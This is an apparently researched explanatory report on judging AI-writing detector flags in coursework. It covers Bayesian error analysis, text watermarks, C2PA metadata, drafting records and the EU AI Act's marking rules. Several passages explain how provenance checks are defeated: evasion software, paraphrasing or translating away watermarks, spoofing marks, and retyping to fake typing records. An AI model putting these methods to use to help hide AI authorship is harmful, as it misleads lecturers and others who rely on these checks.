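Permitted AI use can also make a flag much weaker evidence that a student broke a rule, because students who use AI within the rules get flagged too. To work out how much weaker, we can divide all the essays into three groups. A share m involves prohibited AI use, u only permitted AI use, and h no AI, so m + u + h = 1. The detector flags a share t of the first group, b of the second (the assisted flag rate) and a of the third (the false positive rate).

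Flagged essays that break the rule then make up a share mt of all essays. Flagged essays with permitted AI use make up ub, and flagged essays with no AI make up ha. Dividing the first of these by the total gives

P(violation given flag) = mt / (mt + ub + ha)

The numbers in the following cases are hypothetical. In each, 10% of essays break the rule, the detector flags 90% of those, and its false positive rate is 1%.

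| Permitted AI use (u) | No AI (h) | Assisted flag rate (b) | Flagged essays that involve AI | Flagged essays that break the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | none to flag | 91% | 91% |
| 80% | 10% | 50% | 99.8% | 18% |
| 80% | 10% | 5% | 99.2% | 69% |

In the second case, the detector flags 491 of every 1,000 essays. Of these, 90 break the rule, 400 are like Ana's, and one involves no AI. The lecturer can be almost certain that a flagged essay involved AI, but more than four in five of the flagged students did nothing wrong. Both values of b are realistic, since the studies of AI-edited writing found rates from about 3% for lightly polished peer reviews to 80% for the abstracts that Karr and colleagues had a model rewrite.

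Developers usually advertise low false positive rates and high detection rates, but improving these barely helps here. Even if the false positive rate fell to zero, only 18% of flags would be right. A perfect detector of AI involvement would do even worse, because it would flag all 900 essays in which students used AI. Only 11% of those break the rule, compared with 10% of all essays, so the lecturer would learn almost nothing about who broke it. Only lowering the assisted flag rate makes a large difference. It has to be below about 11% for a flag to be right more often than wrong, and below about 0.5% for 95% of flags to be right.

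The assisted flag rate is an average over every use the rule permits, including uses that leave no trace in the wording. Suppose 600 of the 800 students who followed the rule only asked a chatbot to explain the reading, and the detector flags 1% of their essays. The other 200 had it polish their prose, and the detector flags half of theirs. The average assisted flag rate is then about 13%, and 46% of flagged essays break the rule. A lecturer who knows only that 80% of students use AI legitimately can't work out either figure, because both depend on how those students use it.

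The share of prohibited use is also uncertain. In HEPI's *Student Generative Artificial Intelligence Survey 2026* (2026), the poll of British undergraduates, 12% had put AI-generated text directly into assessed work, but some of them probably had permission, since universities increasingly encourage or require AI in assessments. Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* describes an Edinburgh Napier University survey of more than 6,000 students at British universities. Of those who used AI in their studies, 67% said they would not use it for an assessment if told not to, and 5.2% of habitual users admitted using it most or all of the time when they knew it was forbidden. Students may understate such use. If 30% of essays involved prohibited use and 60% involved permitted use, the 18% in the table would rise to 47%.

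### When rule-breakers hide their AI use

In these cases, nobody tries to fool the detector. Karr and colleagues found that evasion software reduced the flag rate for AI-written and AI-edited abstracts to 4% or less. Suppose every student who breaks the rule uses such software, so t falls from 90% to 4%. Students who follow the rule see no reason to buy it, so the detector still flags half of the rule-following students who use AI.

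Of every 1,000 essays, the detector now flags 4 that break the rule, 400 with permitted AI use and 1 with no AI. Before the lecturer ran the detector, each essay had a 10% chance of breaking the rule. The chance is now about 1% for a flagged essay and 16% for an unflagged one. A flag is now evidence that the student followed the rule, so a lecturer is more likely to find a violation by investigating an unflagged essay than a flagged one.

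In practice, only some rule-breakers will use the software. The detector flags 401 of the 900 essays that follow the rule, or 44.6%. A flag tells the lecturer nothing if the detector flags the same share of the essays that break it. If a share e of rule-breakers evade detection, this happens when

0.04e + 0.90(1 − e) = 0.446

which gives e of about 53%. If fewer rule-breakers than this use the software, a flag still makes a violation more likely. If more do, it makes one less likely.

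The reversal also occurs only if the detector flags a large share of essays with permitted AI use. If it flags only 5% of them, the break-even share rises to 99%. Evasion software can also fail. In the tests on peer reviews, Pangram labelled 45% of disguised AI reviews as AI, but only about 3% of honestly polished ones. At those rates, and with the same three groups, 64% of flags would be right even if every rule-breaker used the software.

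### How much a flag should change the lecturer's mind

A likelihood ratio separates what a flag adds from what the lecturer already had reason to believe. It is the chance of a flag if the student broke the rule, divided by the chance of a flag if the student didn't. For the three groups,

likelihood ratio = t / [(ub + ha) / (u + h)]

The lecturer multiplies the odds of a violation before the flag by this ratio to get the odds after it. For example, a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9, and a ratio of 90 raises those to 90 to 9, or a 91% chance. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them. The table gives the ratio for each case above and its effect on two starting probabilities.

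| Case | Likelihood ratio | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No permitted AI use | 90 | 91% | 99% |
| Assisted flag rate of 5% | 20 | 69% | 95% |
| Assisted flag rate of 50% | 2 | 18% | 67% |
| Assisted flag rate of 50%, and every rule-breaker evades | 0.09 | 1% | 8% |

The same detector can therefore provide strong evidence in one course and almost none in another, depending on what the lecturers allow.

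A student might object to a starting probability based on how many of their peers use ChatGPT. The statistician Robert Matthews, whom Tarran quotes, compares this to convicting someone for living in an area "notorious for criminal gangs". Matthews would start from the chance that this student used it for this assignment, which is fairer but harder to estimate. A lecturer who has found a made-up reference in the essay might reasonably start near 50%, but one who only finds the prose too smooth has much less evidence.

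Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, tested such hunches by having five admissions officers at an American public policy master's programme judge up to 100 application essays each. The detector GPTZero had attributed half of the essays to AI. Of the essays the officers thought were more likely AI than human, GPTZero had attributed 68% to AI. If GPTZero was right, the officers' suspicion had a likelihood ratio of about 2. GPTZero attributed only 9% of the programme's essays to AI in 2023, and at that base rate the same suspicion would have been right about one time in six. If the same smooth prose caused both a lecturer's hunch and a detector's flag, they aren't independent evidence, so the lecturer can't simply multiply their likelihood ratios.

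Schnell points out that a detector's result of "98% AI-generated" might be a rescaled model score, a ranking against other texts or the share of sentences that look like AI, rather than the probability that AI wrote the text. Even if it is a probability, it depends on the base rate of AI-generated text in the collection that the developers used to calibrate the detector. Suppose the 98% was correct for a collection in which half the essays were AI-generated. That corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 49, so in a class where AI wrote 1% of the essays, the probability that AI wrote the flagged essay would be 33%. The probability that the student broke a rule is a separate question.

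### Second looks, total bans and repeated flags

Even a weak flag can help a lecturer decide which essays to look at more closely. Suppose that one essay in ten breaks the rule and that a ten-minute conversation reliably shows whether a student broke it. A lecturer who chose students at random would spend 100 minutes for each violation found. Talking only to flagged students would take about 55 minutes per violation if the assisted flag rate is 50%, and 15 minutes if it is 5%. But if the rate is 50% and every rule-breaker tries to evade detection, each violation would take about 17 hours to find, ten times as long as choosing at random.

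This works only if the second look puts little burden on the student as well and produces new evidence. Bruff doubts that the burden would be small. A conventional plagiarism report shows the matching source, which lecturer and student can examine together, and Bruff has used such reports to teach students how to handle sources. With an AI flag, they have nothing comparable to discuss, and the student may have to prove a negative.

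A university could also ban AI completely, which removes the permitted group. In the case where 491 of 1,000 essays are flagged, 490 of the flags would then be correct. Isley and colleagues studied a programme with such a rule. The programme had always required applicants to declare that they had received no prohibited writing or translation help, and from 2023 the declaration also ruled out generative AI. In the 2025 cycle, 56% of applicants had at least one essay that GPTZero attributed mainly to AI with high confidence. The average was 0.8% in the three cycles before ChatGPT could have had much effect. If the false positive rate has not changed, more than 98% of the flagged applicants in 2025 had broken the rule.

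The ban makes a flag strong proof of a violation, but the violation shows less about the applicant. GPTZero's "AI written" category includes human drafts that AI has rewritten, so an applicant who wrote every essay and then had a chatbot redo the English could be in the same group as one who wrote nothing. The detector flagged 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones. Rejecting everyone it flagged would have removed more than half of all applicants and missed others who broke the rule by using AI more lightly.

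The programme did not screen essays with a detector, but Isley and colleagues estimate that each AI-written essay lowered an applicant's chance of admission in 2023 and 2024 by 1.5 percentage points, after adjusting for hundreds of other characteristics. Unmeasured differences between applicants could explain part of this. The likely cause is that officers marked down essays they suspected, so they were enforcing the rule on hunches with a likelihood ratio of about 2. The programme overhauled its admissions process after seeing the results.

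Several flags on one student may be little stronger evidence of AI use than one flag, because the same plain style or specialist vocabulary may set off the detector every time. A student who never uses AI has a 1 in 100 chance of being flagged on one essay, but the chance of being flagged on two in a row is 1 in 10,000 only if false flags are independent.

Each applicant in the admissions data wrote about five essays, which allows a rough check of whether false flags fall on the same people. In the 2022 cycle, which closed a day after ChatGPT's release, Pangram labelled 2.8% of essays "AI" or "mixed", and 11.9% of applicants had at least one such essay. For every 1,000 applicants, that is about 140 false flags among 119 people, so about 21 were repeats. Independent errors would have produced about 8. The 2020 and 2021 figures show the same pattern, although the numbers are small and the exact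 ratio is uncertain. False flags tend to fall on the same people, but most of the people affected had only one. When honest students use no AI, repeated flags are probably evidence, though weaker than multiplying the error rates suggests.

A student who uses AI within the rules to polish every essay in the same way will probably get similar detector results each time. Suppose the assisted flag rate is 50%, and each student breaks the rule on either all five essays or none. If each flag were independent, five flags out of five would raise the probability of a violation from 10% to about 70%. If the detector instead flags the same students every time, five flags prove no more than one, and the probability stays at the 18% that follows from a single flag. The true figure is likely to be closer to 18%, because students tend to use software in the same way each time.

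Agreement between detectors can be informative if they work differently. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, ran an open version of Pangram and the perplexity-based detector Binoculars on 1.77 million English-language web pages from before 2022, when AI text was rare. 5,278 pages got flags from both, close to the 5,422 expected if the detectors' errors were independent. Flags from two tools this different are therefore much stronger evidence of AI involvement than a flag from one. They still don't show whether the use was permitted, since both detectors may have correctly flagged Ana's essay because a chatbot polished it.

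### Measuring AI use in a population

Detectors can give good estimates of how common AI text is even when many of their individual flags are wrong. Visokay and colleagues analysed more than 5 million web pages and estimated that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. They set their main detector to flag 1% of human text in standard test collections, but on web pages from before 2022 it flagged 4.5% of those in English only and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language. They also ran Pangram's commercial detector on a sample of 20,100 older pages. The main detector had flagged 1,593 of them and Pangram flagged only 2 others, so the main detector's flags on those pages were almost certainly errors.

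If researchers know how often a detector makes mistakes, they can correct for them without knowing which flags are mistaken. Let p be the true share of AI texts. The detector flags a share t of those and a share a of the rest, so the overall flag rate is tp + a(1 − p). Rearranging gives

p = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

Daniotti and colleagues derived this correction for their estimates of AI-written code, and statisticians know it as the Rogan–Gladen adjustment, after a 1978 paper.

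Suppose the main detector flags 40% of bilingual pages in a later month, and that it catches 72% of AI pages, roughly what Visokay and colleagues measured for fully AI-generated English text. With a false-positive rate of 28.5%, the estimated share of AI pages is (40 − 28.5) / (72 − 28.5), or about 26%. Yet only 48% of the flagged pages would contain AI text. We can estimate the overall share if we know how often the detector errs, but to judge one page we would need to know whether it erred on that page. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate model, with two detectors for English and bilingual pages and error rates that varied with the kind of page, but it relies on the same idea.

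Such an estimate doesn't help much with an individual dispute. Visokay and colleagues mention the Caine Prize for African Writing, which put its 2026 winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI. Knowing what share of stories involve AI would give the judges a starting probability, but they would still need evidence about this story.

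The correction depends on accurate error rates. Anyone who used the 1% benchmark rate for the bilingual pages would have estimated that 55% contained AI text, instead of 26%. Elazar and Antoniak (2026) faced a similar problem in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, which tested arXiv's claim that it had to restrict computer science review papers because AI had written too many of them. One of their two methods attributed 13.1% of review papers from before ChatGPT to AI, but only 1.9% of other papers. Without correction, that method would have shown an 11-point gap between the two groups before AI writing was common. After correction, they still found more AI text in review papers from 2023 to 2025 than in other papers from those years (21.4% compared with 14.0%).

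A weak detector also magnifies small errors in the flag rate. The early OpenAI tool's true and false positive rates were only 17 points apart, so a one-point error would change the estimate by about six points. With the 90% and 1% rates used above, the same error would change it by about one point.

Even a well-corrected estimate measures how many essays contain AI text, not how many break the rules. In the second case in the first table, the detector flags 49.1% of essays, and 10% break the rule. A university that assumed nobody used AI legitimately would correct that 49.1% to 54% and conclude that 54% of essays broke the rule. For the same reason, Turnitin's 15% is not an estimate of how many students cheat. To estimate that, a university would also need to know how many students use AI within the rules and how often the detector flags their work.

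## Watermarks, signed metadata and records of how a work was made

Detectors infer how someone made a text from its finished wording, but AI companies and authors can also create evidence during the work itself. A chatbot can build a watermark into its choice of words, software can attach a signed record to a file, and a writer can keep drafts. These methods don't rely on style, so they don't mistake plain human writing for a chatbot's. But they work only if somebody created the evidence and nobody has removed it, and a mark of AI involvement may not distinguish Ana's essay from Ben's.

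### How a text watermark works

A chatbot often has several equally good candidates for its next word. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of "The weather today was cold and", which could continue with "grey" or "overcast". The choice is normally random. In a watermarked model, a secret key influences it, and over a few hundred words these choices form a pattern that only someone with the key can find.

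The green list is the easiest scheme to follow. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) tested it against people and software trying to remove the mark. Before the model picks each token, the watermarking software combines the key with the previous token and uses the result to label a random part of the vocabulary green. It then raises the scores of the green tokens a little, so the model picks them more often. The list changes with the previous token, so "grey" might be green after "and" but not after "rather".

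To test a text, the company needs the key but not the model. It works out the green list at each position again and counts the green tokens. If a text has T tokens, g of them are green, and the list covers a share p of the vocabulary, then

z = (g − pT) / sqrt(p(1 − p)T)

The z-score is how far the count of green tokens lies above what chance predicts, in standard deviations. Suppose the green list covers half the vocabulary and 130 of 200 tokens are green. Chance predicts 100, the standard deviation is about 7.1, and z is about 4.2. If each token in a human text were an independent coin toss, about one text in 75,000 would reach 130. The usual normal approximation gives one in 90,000. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) warns that tests based on z produce more false positives than expected, so a company still has to measure its false positive rate on human writing. Repetitive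 texts are one likely problem, because a repeated phrase contains the same green tokens each time and the formula counts them as new evidence.

Mixing human-written text with AI text weakens the watermark signal. If a student pastes those 200 tokens into an essay with 800 of their own, about 530 of the 1,000 tokens will be green, compared with 500 expected by chance, and z falls to 1.9. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore also used a test that searches for the stretch of text with the highest z, which can find a pasted passage.

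Rewriting has a similar effect. If it halves the surplus of green tokens, the detector needs four times as much text to reach the same z, which is 800 tokens in this example. Kirchenbauer and colleagues asked 14 graduate students to paraphrase watermarked passages and offered gift certificates to those who best removed the watermark while keeping the meaning. On average, the watermark could still be detected with about 800 tokens of text, at a threshold that allows one false positive in 100,000.

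### Watermarks in use

A green list makes a model use some words more often than it otherwise would, which can harm its writing. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind system that avoids this by choosing each token through a tournament. The software draws candidates according to the model's probabilities, so a likely word may enter several times. It then combines the key with the previous four tokens to give every candidate a random score of 0 or 1. The candidates compete in pairs, with new scores in each round. The higher score wins, and ties are broken at random.

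Three rounds need eight candidates. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds, which would need about a billion candidates, but software can calculate the result without drawing them. Averaged over the random scores, each word wins exactly as often as the model would have chosen it. To detect the watermark, the company recalculates the scores of the words in a text and averages them. The average should be close to 0.5 for unmarked text and higher for marked text.

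Google tested SynthID-Text on its Gemini chatbot by comparing users' ratings of about 20 million watermarked and unwatermarked responses, and found no significant difference. Gemini has used it since, and Anthropic uses a version of it for Claude. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the watermark covers all 19 Claude models listed there, wherever people use them. It may be unreliable on six older models if a developer changes the settings that control randomness.

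OpenAI's system, textGrain, has a narrower reach. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*, reports that the company applies it to eligible output in the EU and that developers elsewhere can switch it on. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations.

OpenAI's own test results support that description. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports a detection rate of about 80% for 200-token passages, at a threshold meant to allow 1% false positives. Changing a quarter of the words lowers that rate to 17%. A positive test on an edited passage is still useful evidence that an OpenAI model was involved, but a negative test means very little, because 83% of passages from a watermarked model would also test negative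 after being edited this much.

Changing a quarter of the words can destroy far more than a quarter of the watermark signal. In SynthID-Text, each token's scores depend on the four tokens before it, so replacing one token also scrambles the scores of the next four. If someone replaces a random quarter of the tokens, only about 24% of positions keep both their original token and the original four before it. OpenAI's method may work differently. The graduate students' paraphrases were easier to detect partly because the texts were longer and partly because that watermark's green list depended on only one previous token and biased word choice more strongly.

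The strength of a watermark also depends on the subject. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", Claude has to write "Mathematica", so there is no word choice for the watermark to influence. Factual passages and code therefore carry less of the watermark than an essay does, and code may carry almost none outside its comments.

### What a watermark shows about the writer

A watermark's strength depends on how many words the model chose. The table shows what to expect from a watermarked model when the text is long enough to test.

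| Use of AI | Watermark | Source of the ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects only the grammar of a human draft | Faint or none | Author |
| Rephrases a human draft throughout | Usually detectable | Author |
| Translates a human draft | Usually detectable | Author |
| Writes an essay from the question | Usually detectable | AI |
| Writes an essay that a student then completely rewords | None | AI |
| Supplies an argument that a student writes up | None | AI |

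If Ana asks Claude only to correct her grammar, a watermark test is probably less likely to flag her essay than some of the detectors that flag polished prose. If she also asks for smoother phrasing, or has Claude translate the essay from her first language, the result may carry the same watermark as Ben's. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) notes that even proofreading or formatting may trigger a detection. Anthropic acknowledges that the watermark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited.

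Translation can also remove a mark. If Ben translates a watermarked essay with software that adds no mark of its own, none of the original words remain. He could also use an unmarked model from the start. Dathathri and colleagues point out that watermarking is difficult to enforce on open models, which people can download and run themselves. Watermarks are therefore most likely to remain in the work of people who had no reason to hide their AI use.

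A watermark could also be forged. Dathathri and colleagues list this attack, called "spoofing", among those that researchers are still studying. Someone who learns enough of the pattern could write a text that appears to come from a company's model, and perhaps submit it under another person's name. This is probably rare in coursework, but it is a reason not to treat a very high z as proof of where a text came from.

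### Signed metadata

Signed metadata can carry much more detail than a watermark. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and camera makers, photo-editing software and AI companies use it. A C2PA record, also called a Content Credential, names the software that made the record, lists the actions that software performed and can link to the records of earlier files. It also contains a digital signature and a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Checking software can use these to detect changes to the contents or the record.

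A C2PA record can state what kind of source the content came from, using one code for media that a generative model made from scratch and another for media that someone edited or combined using such a model. Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a summit with a camera that supports the standard, crops it, and uses AI to remove a litter bin. The final record can list the camera's original file, the crop and the AI edit. The record for a wholly generated picture of the same summit would start with the AI model and list no camera file.

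This record is closer to what an editor needs than a single mark of AI involvement. But the editor can't tell from "AI edit" whether the photographer removed a litter bin or a person, and may still have to ask for the original. The signature shows who issued the record and that nobody has changed the file since, but the record may be incomplete. Someone could also photograph an AI image on a screen with a real camera and get a genuine camera record for the result.

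Some records contain little detail in the first place. Claude's credential on an image file shows only that Claude made or processed the file, so it can't distinguish making from processing any better than a text watermark can.

Metadata is also easy to lose. Taking a screenshot, converting the file or saving it again can remove the metadata, and a platform may strip it from everything users upload. Someone who sees the picture later can't tell whether it ever had any. For this reason, OpenAI adds both C2PA metadata and a SynthID watermark to pictures from its tools, and lets the public check for them online. According to OpenAI, the watermark is more likely to survive but generally provides less context. After a platform strips the metadata, the check may therefore give the same result for a retouched photograph and an invented one.

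### The technical half of the EU Code

The EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output, and in June 2026 the European Commission published a voluntary code on how to comply. Section 1 of *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, sets out two layers of marking for images, audio, video and text in files such as PDFs: signed metadata and a watermark that people can't perceive. Free-form text, such as a chatbot reply that a user copies into an email, can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. Companies have to add one when the text is longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words.

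The metadata must record whether AI generated or manipulated the content. The type of edit, such as object removal, best separates retouching from invention, but recording it is optional, and the Code recommends combining several edits into a single marker. Signatories must try to preserve existing metadata when their AI systems process a file, but the Code only encourages social media platforms and search engines to preserve it.

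Signatories must also provide a way to detect their marks. For free-form text, they may restrict access to verified experts because the results can be unreliable or misleading. These experts include journalists, researchers and educational organisations, so a university might have access when the student it accuses does not. The restriction is supposed to be temporary. It also has a security purpose, because anyone with unlimited access to a detector could keep editing a text until the mark disappeared.

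Restricted access makes results hard to dispute. Stellman's *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (2026) points out that most people can't test for Claude's mark, and *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, adds that nobody can independently confirm the key-holder's result. The Code partly addresses this by requiring a company to supply, on request, a signed copy of the result with a timestamp and a hash of the text. An appeal panel could then confirm exactly what the university tested, but not whether the detector was right.

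Each company has its own key, so a lecturer who doesn't know which chatbot a student used may have to try several detectors. If ten detectors each have a 1% false positive rate and their errors are independent, a human-written essay has almost a 10% chance of at least one false match. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their detectors work together through a common query method, a shared detector, a readable signpost in the content that points to the right detector, or a comparable solution. A signpost could reduce false matches because the lecturer would run only one test. A shared service that runs every test would need stricter thresholds to do the same.

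The Code requires low error rates and resistance to paraphrasing and translation, but only as far as technically feasible. *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) notes that no widely accepted benchmarks exist yet, so companies will initially rely on their own tests. OpenAI's 80% may therefore not be comparable with another company's figure. According to the Code, "forensic" detection, which looks for AI content that has lost its marks, is also not yet mature enough to meet the Act's standards.

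Companies can also keep a log of their models' output and compare a disputed text with it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that this worked as well as or better than watermarking after software had paraphrased the text, but worse when a short AI passage was inside a long human document. The Code allows logging as a supplement, with user controls over what the company stores and for how long. It does not generally require companies to keep prompts, which protects privacy. But the prompts would show that Ana gave the chatbot her own draft and that Ben gave it only the essay question.

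As of 18 November 2026, the European Commission listed 103 signatories to Section 1 of the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Amazon, Apple, xAI and DeepSeek were not on the list. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act if it applies to them, and may mark their output anyway. For example, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) names Apple as a partner in Google's work on AI transparency. Several major chatbots should therefore produce marked text in the EU, but an unmarked essay could still have come from an open model or from a company that uses no watermark.

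### Drafts, version histories and typing records

Many word processors save a version history, a form of process evidence that lets a reader see earlier drafts of a document. Ana's might show her paragraphs growing over several days before she pasted in the corrected version, while Ben's might show a complete essay arriving at once. Both histories contain a large paste, but Ana's also contains the draft it replaced. A lecturer can compare that draft with the corrected version to see what the chatbot changed, which detectors such as EditLens have to estimate from the final version alone.

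Typing records are more detailed. Authorship-tracking tools can log keystrokes, pauses, deletions and pastes, and some can replay the writing or label each passage as typed or pasted. People who compose as they type tend to stop, go back and revise, unlike people copying from another screen, who tend to type steadily from beginning to end. A record full of abandoned sentences and reordered paragraphs is therefore good evidence that someone worked on the prose.

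But Ben could retype a chatbot's essay from his phone and add some false starts, or use software that imitates human typing. An honest writer might draft on paper, dictate, or paste in notes from another program, and leave a record that looks like copying. A large paste, like a detector's flag, is weaker evidence the more often honest writers produce one, so it proves little in a class where most students draft elsewhere.

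Even a complete typing record covers only what happened in the document. If a student got the argument from a chatbot in another window and then worked hard to write it up, the record would show that work but not the chatbot's contribution. Chat logs could fill that gap, but a student can hand over one conversation and leave out another. An oral explanation tests whether the author understands the argument now, not whether they thought of it.

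Records of how a work was made can also expose private information about the writer. They may show when someone works and what they decided not to say, and unusual typing patterns may reflect an illness or disability. A journalist's early drafts may name confidential sources. Letting authors keep their own records limits this intrusion but makes the records easier to alter or withhold. Records that the institution collects automatically are harder to fake, but collecting them means monitoring everyone to catch a few people.

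Someone also has to read these histories. At 15 minutes each, checking 200 essays would take 50 hours, while checking five disputed ones would take 75 minutes. Writers may also have to use approved software and avoid tools that would break the record. Many people keep no drafts simply because nobody asked them to, so an institution that wants to rely on process evidence has to ask for it before they start writing.

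## Labelling laws and where they draw the line at editing

Several governments now require some kinds of AI content to be marked as such. Their laws mostly bind the companies that supply AI tools, the organisations that publish with them and the platforms that carry the results, so they don't determine what a student must tell a lecturer. They still affect Ana, because where a law draws the line between editing and generating can determine whether the chatbot adds a watermark to her corrected essay.

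The EU's AI Act has some of the most detailed rules. Article 50(2) requires providers (the companies that put AI systems on the market) to mark the text, images, audio and video their systems produce in a way that software can recognise as AI-generated. Article 50(4) requires deployers (people and organisations that use AI systems professionally) to put a visible or audible label on deepfakes and on some text about matters of public interest. A watermark doesn't count as a label because readers can't see it without a special tool.

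The European Commission's *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026) gives guidelines on these duties, including who counts as a deployer. A newspaper does, but reporters working under its instructions do not. Nor does a company that leaves decisions about AI to the advertising agency it hires, or a platform that only passes on other people's content. Neither Ana nor Ben has to label an essay, because text counts as published only if a fairly large, open-ended group of people can read it. But the company behind the chatbot may have to mark the chatbot's output.

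### Dates, fines and enforcement

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of generative systems that were already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Deployers had no grace period for labels. Content made before 2 August needs no mark or label, except that an AI-generated public-interest text needs a label if someone publishes it after that date without a proper review.

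Regulators can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is whichever is lower.

The European Commission approved the text of the guidelines on 20 July. Its web page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), was last updated on 5 November and describes them as adopted. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. But regulators are likely to follow them closely, according to an analysis by the law firm Bird & Bird that Conventus Law published.

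There is little sign of enforcement yet. National authorities will do much of it, and the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) expected the strictness of the marking rules to depend at first on each authority's approach. Only eight member states had notified the Commission of their single contact point by March 2026, although the deadline was August 2025, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the European AI Board, which brings together the member states, had enforcement priorities and the new transparency duties on its agenda when it met on 17 September. No fine under Article 50 appears to have become public by early December.

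### What counts as standard editing

Under paragraph 2, a provider doesn't have to mark output if the system only helped with standard editing, or if it didn't substantially alter the material the user supplied or its meaning. The European Commission describes standard editing as preparing existing content for publication, for example by correcting its grammar or format, without generating anything new. An edit goes beyond this if it materially changes the content in a way that affects its "meaning, style or intent". The guidelines give examples of edits that count as standard and edits that don't.

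| Content | No mark needed | Mark needed |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Correcting grammar and spelling, minor polishing, translation | Summarising, or rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning |
| Photographs | Minor cropping, removing red-eye, blurring faces, turning black and white into colour | Removing or adding people or objects in a way that changes the meaning, replacing a face, changing someone's body shape or skin colour |
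| Audio | Reducing noise, transcribing a conversation | Imitating a particular person's voice realistically |
| Video | Limited stabilisation, rescaling, automatic transitions | Realistic footage of events that never happened |

The test is mainly whether an edit changes the substance of the content. Translation needs no mark, although it replaces every word of a text. Removing a minister from a photograph of a summit does need one, even if the edit alters only a small part of the image.

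Ana's request for correct grammar and smoother phrasing probably falls within the exception, if the chatbot does only what she asked. A thorough rewrite that keeps her argument is harder to classify. The general definition requires a mark for any material change of style, but the example for text requires one only if the rewriting changes style, structure *and* meaning. The abstracts that Karr and colleagues had a model rewrite may fall between the two, since the model was asked to make the prose sound better, not to change the science. The guidelines are least clear about this kind of rewriting, where a clear rule would be most useful because it is also what detectors are worst at distinguishing from composition.

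The Commission also moved the line during drafting. The law firm Covington reported that the draft of 8 May treated translation and the colouring of black-and-white photographs as substantive changes, along with summaries, object removal and altered faces. The Commission took comments until 3 June, and the final text exempts translation and colouring. A translation tool that would have needed a watermark under the draft no longer needs one, although the Act itself did not change.

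For translation, the final position fits a substance test better, at least when the translation is accurate. Someone who works out an argument in Polish and has software put it into English has supplied all of the ideas. Under the exemption, their work doesn't have to carry the same mark as work by people who had a chatbot do the thinking. Colouring is more doubtful, because a black-and-white photograph doesn't show whether a flag was red or green. The software has to guess, and a wrong guess could mislead a historian.

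The translation exemption also means that AI-written text can end up unmarked. If Ben has a chatbot write his essay in French and a separate tool translate it into English, the chatbot has to mark the French version, but none of those words remain in the English one, and the translation tool doesn't have to add its own mark. The May draft would have required it to.

### Applying the exception to one reply at a time

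The guidelines apply the exception to the output instead of the system, because a general chatbot may correct a comma in one reply and write a whole essay in the next. Its provider must mark the essay but need not mark the text with the corrected comma. A spell-checker does only one job, so its maker can decide once whether its output needs marking.

It would be hard for the provider to decide which replies to mark from the user's request alone, marking replies to "write an essay" but not to "correct my grammar", because models often do more than users ask. In the study of polished Arabic articles, a model told to change 10% of the text replaced nearly 40% of the words. People also combine requests, such as asking for corrected grammar and a new paragraph on the opposing view. The marking duty covers mixed human and AI content, so a single added paragraph could bring the whole reply under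 it.

Comparing the reply with the user's draft would be more reliable, and the provider has both. But most ways of comparing two texts measure how much the wording changed, while the legal question is mainly whether the meaning did. Deleting "not" from "this drug is not safe for children" changes one word and reverses the advice. A second AI model could judge whether the meaning had changed, but it would sometimes be wrong and would add cost to every reply.

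Timing is another difficulty, because a watermark like SynthID-Text goes in as the model chooses each word, before there is a finished reply to compare with the draft. The company could generate an unmarked reply, compare it with the draft, and generate a marked version if the changes were substantial. It could also add a watermark to the finished reply, which the EU's Code of Practice allows.

Marking everything is simpler for a provider, and the exceptions don't forbid it; they only say when marking isn't required. A provider also risks a fine if it leaves out a required mark, while the guidelines mention no penalty for adding an unnecessary one. The main legal reason not to mark everything is that marking must be reliable, meaning that it should accurately distinguish AI-generated or manipulated content from other content. A company that marked text after only correcting its commas would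 arguably fail to meet that requirement. But until a regulator addresses this, Ana can't count on the exemption to keep a watermark out of her essay.

**Source code.** The marking duty doesn't cover computer code. The European Commission reasons that the duty exists to prevent people from being deceived, and that code is meant for a computer to run. The exclusion also covers configuration files and database queries, and can extend to comments in ordinary English if they are an integral part of the code. Bird & Bird's lawyers thought the May draft would still require a mark on a separate README file (the document that explains a program to its users) and on an explanation that a coding assistant wrote alongside the program. The final guidelines don't mention README files. A lecturer who sets programming exercises therefore can't expect the law to ensure that submissions carry an AI mark, even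 when students paste in a chatbot's whole answer.

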